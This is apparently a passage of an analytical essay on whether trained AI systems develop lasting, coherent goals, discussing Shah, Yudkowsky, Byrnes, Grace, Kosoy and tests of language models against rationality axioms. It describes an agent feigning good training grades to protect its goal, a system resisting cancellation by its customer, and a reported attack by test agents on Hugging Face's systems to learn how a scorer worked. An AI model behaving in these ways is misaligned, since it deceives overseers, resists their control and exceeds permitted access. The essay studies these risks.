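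The grade also covers only a limited time. Suppose we train three robot couriers for ten minutes at a time. One cares about the parcels it delivers in those ten minutes, one cares about the parcels it will deliver all year, and one follows a routine that happens to be fast. All three can deliver five parcels and get the same grade. But if the courier with the year-long goal spends four minutes charging its battery for tomorrow, it delivers only three, and training then works against its concern for tomorrow.

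However, if that courier understands that it is in training, it may deliver all five parcels to stop the training from changing its goal. Its grades would then be as good as those of a courier that cares only about the next ten minutes, so the developers couldn't tell from the grades which one they had built. This possibility makes lasting goals harder to rule out, but it doesn't explain how the courier came to have one.

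Longer training tasks would change this. If the grade counted a whole year of deliveries, charging the battery would raise it, and training would favour couriers that look a year ahead. So training on results can produce agents that competently pursue whatever the grade measures, over the period it covers. We need a further reason to expect them to keep pursuing it afterwards. One possible reason is that a network may learn a general goal, such as delivering parcels, more easily than a goal with a time limit, but that depends on how networks generalise.

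Shah has moved some way towards Yudkowsky's view. When he wrote his essay, he doubted that reinforcement learning with large neural networks would lead to general AI. He later thought this was more likely, which made him more inclined to expect powerful AI to be goal-directed. He still doesn't think it is clear that such training leads to goal-directed systems.

### A stock market in a classroom

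Competition might favour goals about the future even if nobody trained for them. Two commenters argued about this using a pretend stock market in a school. The pupils don't care how much play money they make, but they love to see prices match funny numbers, such as 67 or 69. If one pupil will sell shares at 67 and another will buy them at 69, anyone could make 2 on every share by trading with both, but nobody does because nobody wants play money.

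The other commenter answered that the jokers would quickly run out of money. Pupils who trade consistently would come to dominate the market, so any random variation in how pupils trade would push the market towards coherence.

How quickly this happens depends on the details. Suppose 30 pupils start with 1,000 each in play money, and one of them wants play money and makes 2 on each of 100 shares a day. That pupil has 14,000 of the 30,000 after a term of 65 school days, and all of it after 145 days.

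This works only if somebody already wants play money, and if losing it stops the others from trading. If the teacher refilled every account each morning, the jokers could keep trading forever. Even when the market works as the commenter expects, it changes who does most of the trading, not what the jokers want. A school with 30 jokers and no profit-seeker would end the term with the same inconsistent prices it started with.

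In AI development, companies and their customers keep using models that do well on their tests and stop using others. This selects strongly for models that pass the tests, but a model can pass without having goals that extend beyond them.

### Research in a closed box

Byrnes argues for a source of lasting goals that doesn't depend on any particular test. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he imagines closing a box with an AI inside and opening it much later to find huge intellectual progress, like that of human civilisation over centuries. The AI can't ask anyone outside which of its new ideas are good, so it needs its own way to select ideas, plans and strategies. Byrnes claims that this selection has to depend on their consequences if it is to keep working. As the subjective centuries pass, whatever the AI learned from human writing before the box closed has less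 and less influence, until everything comes from the process that selects by consequences.

The argument is persuasive about ideas, because a method that nobody checks against results will accumulate errors, and a style copied from human writing won't correct them. The argument also explains why today's models might be a poor guide to a system that learned for centuries without us, since so much of what they do comes from human text.

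But selecting ideas by their consequences doesn't require an agent that wants the world to be a certain way. Suppose the box contains one program that proposes proofs and another that checks them, and it keeps and builds on every proof that passes. After a thousand years, it could contain an enormous amount of mathematics, selected only by whether each proof passed. This is an easier case than science or engineering, where the AI would have to choose experiments and decide what to build. Even there, the system as a whole might select ideas by their consequences without any one agent in it doing so. Human science discards false theories over the centuries even though many scientists work out of curiosity or habit, and none of them lives to see most of the results.

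Byrnes could reply that an arrangement able to do centuries of science would be dangerous whichever part of it we called the agent. That may be right, but we would have to show that the arrangement selects for changes to the world outside the box, not just for good theories inside it. Developers can also leave the box open and keep checking the work and retraining the system, although supervision might slow the work.

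### Customers with long projects

Many people expect AI systems to have long-term goals because customers will pay for systems that can finish long projects. Shah also thinks that people will probably build goal-directed agents.

Demand favours AI systems that persist through setbacks but let the customer change or cancel the project. Suppose a city hires an AI system to manage the construction of a bridge for two years. It wants the system to find another supplier if one goes bankrupt, and to change the schedule if winter comes early. A system that gave up at each setback would lose the contract to one that didn't. But the city also wants to be able to move the bridge 50 metres upstream or cancel it, so a system that treated cancellation as another setback to overcome would be a worse product.

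Customers may not notice whether the system they are buying only persists through ordinary setbacks or also resists being cancelled. If one project in a hundred is cancelled, a city that studies ten past projects has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding a cancellation among them. It will mostly see the system overcoming ordinary setbacks. If the easiest way to build a persistent system also makes it resist cancellation, the market may not correct this until many cities have bought one.

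Some customers want results that last long after the work ends, such as a bridge that stands for a hundred years. Caring about the bridge's condition that far ahead seems useful for its manager, but a manager who simply follows the building code would also use good steel. The code is a set of rules about how to build, which engineers wrote after learning why earlier bridges fell down. Following it lets someone with no interest in the distant future build something that lasts, at least when the problem resembles earlier ones.

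A system could also make plans and leave people to carry them out, as Shah suggested when he compared such a planner to Google Maps. Kosoy thinks this makes little difference. If people follow a plan they can't understand, they are just an extension of the machine. If they can understand it, they could review it and let the machine carry it out, which would be faster.

Her argument is strong when people approve a whole plan once, but weaker when they review the work at every stage. The city might understand the first month of the plan and learn enough from the results to reject the second. A machine can advise on the second month without having a preference about whether the city takes its advice. But review takes time, and Kosoy doubts that systems that leave much of the planning to people can compete with fully autonomous ones. She doesn't think planning divides into a hard part for the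 machine and an easy part for the user.

She is also sceptical of systems that learn to plan by imitating people. She expects them to be more cautious and use computing power less efficiently than systems designed to plan from the start. Even a much faster copy of human reasoning might need more data than a better method. If she is right, competition favours systems designed to plan, but that doesn't determine what they plan for. Such a system could build the city's bridge and have no further aims once the city accepts it.

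Kosoy draws a related distinction between weak and strong goal-directedness. A system that plans far ahead for its user may be goal-directed only in the weak sense, with no fixed preferences of its own, since the user's wishes change and may conflict. She expects well-aligned AI to be only weakly goal-directed, because people are too. But she thinks the strong kind is worth studying as a simpler case, much as we need to understand atoms before molecules.

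### Conflicts inside an agent

Training and commerce might give an AI system many small preferences without making them fit together. Grace argues that conflicts between these preferences then create pressure towards stronger goals. Under this pressure, the agent may change itself, its makers may change it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors.

In one of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for one that includes morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership no better than the original, and loses $52 over a year.

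We could say that the assistant wanted to make exactly those three purchases, in which case it made no mistake. But if its choices come from separate likings for gym memberships, better memberships and saving money, which it weighs differently each time, then it has a reason to change, even if an observer could defend its choices. Grace compares this to two couples in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. We expect the couple who disagree to settle the matter eventually and drive off.

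Grace's argument doesn't conflict with Shah's proof, because she is talking about the preferences an agent actually has, while the proof concerns those we can attribute to it from its behaviour. One commenter objected that she doesn't satisfactorily explain what an agent's actual preferences are. When she tries, she describes them as a tendency to favour certain results across a range of circumstances, which is again a fact about behaviour. This makes the pressure hard to measure. But in software, we can at least look for separate mechanisms that push in different directions, as we could listen to the couples in the cars.

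Grace expects an agent that resolves its conflicts to end up much as it started, but less wasteful. Suppose an agent is willing to trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue balls. It may buy a red ball for fifteen and sell it for ten, losing five blue balls each time. She thinks it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to start valuing some exact sequence of trades or something unrelated to balls. At a fixed rate, it will get more of what it already wanted. By the same reasoning, a company that gets a new chief executive with different aims every few weeks achieves less than one that sticks to any one of their plans.

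She also expects that AI systems with anything like preferences will start out caring about ordinary things, such as money, points and clicks. Resolving conflicts among those preferences would then make the systems better at getting these things, and would rarely turn them into agents that only twitch.

This is a good argument that coherence makes goals stronger, but it doesn't show that coherence makes them last longer. Grace gives the example of an agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. It has no conflict to resolve, so it has no reason of its own to change. Similarly, an assistant that cares only about the current conversation can be consistent. Resolving any conflicts in its preferences will probably make it serve that conversation better, but won't make it care about next year.

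If an AI's maker refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it's Tuesday, the two of them together have wasted money. The maker then has a reason to bring the AI's preferences closer to their own. Whether this gives the AI longer-term goals depends on what the maker wants it to do.

Resolving conflicts might still give an agent longer-term goals if it already has some concern for the future. One commenter on Shah's essay suggested that if an AI is partly goal-directed, that part will tend to remove the rest. Shah found this plausible but said a proof would need some assumption about what the rest of the AI is like. Whether a preference survives also depends on what kind it is. Someone who is disgusted by insects may happily build a robot to pick them up, and might even agree to lose the disgust if it interfered with something important. A wish that people stay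 in control the whole time is harder to bypass, because it concerns the world and not just the agent's own actions. An agent with this wish would want any successor it built to share it.

### How strong the pressure is

Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), of which she was the primary author, lists four things that something like the following would have to be true of before an agent changes itself:

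- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of a loss is large enough to make the problem a priority.
- The possible loss gives it a motive to become coherent.
- It is able to alter its own preferences.

An agent with the circular preferences over fruit could fail each of these conditions. It may have thousands of preferences and no list of them, so it never notices the circle. If it meets a trader once a year and loses three cents, the loss is too small to justify spending an hour on fixing the problem. It might also reason that each of the three trades was an improvement, so paying three cents to end up with the same apple must be an improvement too. And if it is a language model whose weights stay fixed while people use it, it can't change its preferences.

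The condition about motive is the most puzzling. If an agent's preferences really conflict, they don't provide a consistent standard by which it would be better off without the conflict. Grace isn't sure that such an agent, judging by its own preferences, should want to reform them. She thinks such agents often do want to in practice, as people do when they notice that they want incompatible things.

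People also show that the pressure can be weak, since humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still make inconsistent choices in Allais's problem. Grace warns against concluding that machines will be equally slow, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took us much longer. A machine might also be able to inspect and edit its preferences far more easily than we can, but its developers might then find it easy to edit as well.

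Shah agreed that Grace's argument makes sense, but he too was unsure how large the effect is. Both think the argument probably doesn't apply to a system with no goals at all. The effect could become substantial as soon as a system has some weak goals, or only when the system is already very close to pursuing a single goal. These possibilities lead to quite different predictions about language models, and we can't tell which is right from thought experiments about coloured balls.

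### Testing models for consistency

Researchers have begun to test how closely language models follow the axioms. Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposes a systematic way to do this but didn't run new experiments. The original axioms cover choices among all possible lotteries, which nobody can test, so Andrews uses existing theorems that hold for a finite number of choices. De Finetti (1937), Afriat (1967), and Echenique and Saito (2015) proved that a given set of answers fits some set of beliefs or preferences if and only if the answers pass a certain check. If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show that it is irrational by that standard.

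One of the checks uses shopping. Suppose a model buys fruit on two days, with £10 each day:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | The model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas |

On Monday, Tuesday's fruit would have cost only £8, so the model seems to prefer Monday's. On Tuesday, Monday's fruit would also have cost £8, so the model seems to prefer Tuesday's. If it had swapped the two purchases, it would have got the same fruit over the two days for £16 instead of £20.

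Economists measure such waste with the critical cost efficiency index. We shrink the budgets used in the comparisons until the conflict disappears, and the index is the largest fraction at which it has gone. Here it is 0.8, because at that point each alternative costs the whole of the reduced budget. A consistent shopper scores 1. (A shopper can also score 1 despite an inconsistency if some alternative costs exactly the whole budget, but Andrews shows that this has probability zero if we draw the prices suitably at random and the shopper always spends everything.)

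Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average consistency score was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. However, each problem had only two goods and there were relatively few budgets, so the model had limited opportunity to make inconsistent choices.

We can infer almost nothing about the model's preferences from this result. A shopper who spends everything on apples gets the same score of 1 as a shopper who spends everything on bananas. The test also assumes that the day of purchase doesn't matter. Someone who wanted bananas on Monday and apples on Tuesday, whatever they cost, could have made the purchases in the table without wasting any money.

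Andrews describes two other checks of this kind. The first tests only beliefs. Suppose a model says that the chance of rain is 0.6 and the chance of no rain is 0.5. We can sell it a ticket for each outcome at those prices, where each ticket pays 1 if its outcome happens. The model spends 1.1, gets back 1 and loses 0.1 whether or not it rains. The second check tests beliefs and preferences together by having the model divide money between tickets for different events. If the model buys more rain tickets and fewer dry-weather tickets when rain tickets become relatively more expensive, no combination of fixed probabilities and aversion to risk can explain its choices. Andrews found no study that had used this second check on a language model.

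Tests of whether language models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms have given mixed results. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations, though models that reasoned for longer before answering did substantially better. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms of expected utility, and took this to mean that increasingly coherent value systems emerge as models grow. In *Incoherent values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) then stress-tested the models and found that a good deal of incoherence remained. Andrews concludes that the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding is still in dispute.

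Mazeika and colleagues also looked at the content of the preferences and sometimes found unappealing ones. This part of their work bears more directly on what models want, because the axioms allow any goals. But a model may reliably say that it prefers one event to another without ever doing anything to bring it about. A goal in the sense that worries people also has to guide what the model does when nobody is asking about its preferences.

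It is also unclear whose preferences these tests measure. In Wen (2025), which Andrews also cites, telling models to act as a particular kind of expert, such as an economist or a biotechnologist, made their choices substantially less consistent. Andrews recommends giving a model one role for each set of questions and checking for consistency only within that role. This makes sense for testing whether the model can play a rational investor. But if a model has different preferences in each role, consistency within the roles doesn't suggest it has a lasting goal of its own. We would want to know which preferences stay the same when the role changes.

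Andrews suggests that developers could also use these checks in training, by penalising inconsistent answers. He stresses that this wouldn't replace other training, since a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and preferences. His proposal shows that coherence could arise without any of the sources of lasting goals discussed so far. For example, a model could avoid the shopping penalty by always spending half its money on apples and half on bananas. This simple rule would make its shopping perfectly consistent without requiring any goal for what happened to the fruit.

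To test whether a model has a lasting goal, we would have to give it a chance to affect something after its task ends. Suppose a programming agent has an hour to write code, after which a grader runs the code and checks nothing else. The agent could use ten minutes to leave notes for whoever works on the code next month. If it does, it may care about next month, or it may just have learned that good programmers leave notes. We could separate these explanations by telling it that the company will delete the code tonight. If it still writes the notes, it is probably following a habit. If it stops, it is at least responding to what it expects to happen, although it may still be doing what it thinks its user wants.

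### What the attack on Hugging Face shows

Yudkowsky cites the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example of what training on results produces. METR thought the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to understand how their test's scorer worked.

Yudkowsky is right that agents with arbitrary, conflicting preferences about every small decision couldn't have carried out this attack, because breaking into another company's systems takes many steps, and each has to make the next possible. The attack is therefore strong evidence against the idea that capable agents might be as aimless as the robot that only twitches.

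But the agents needed to be consistent only about the steps that mattered to the attack. They could have had circular preferences about fruit, or about how to lay out their code, and still got into Hugging Face. The attack also didn't require a goal that extended beyond the test. An agent would have had a reason to study the scorer whether it wanted a good score on this test, good scores on every future test, or control of computers for some later purpose.

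Once it understood how the scoring worked, an agent that cared only about its score in this test would have had no further use for Hugging Face's systems, except perhaps to use what it had learned. An agent with plans for later would instead have tried to keep its access or leave behind something that would outlast the test.
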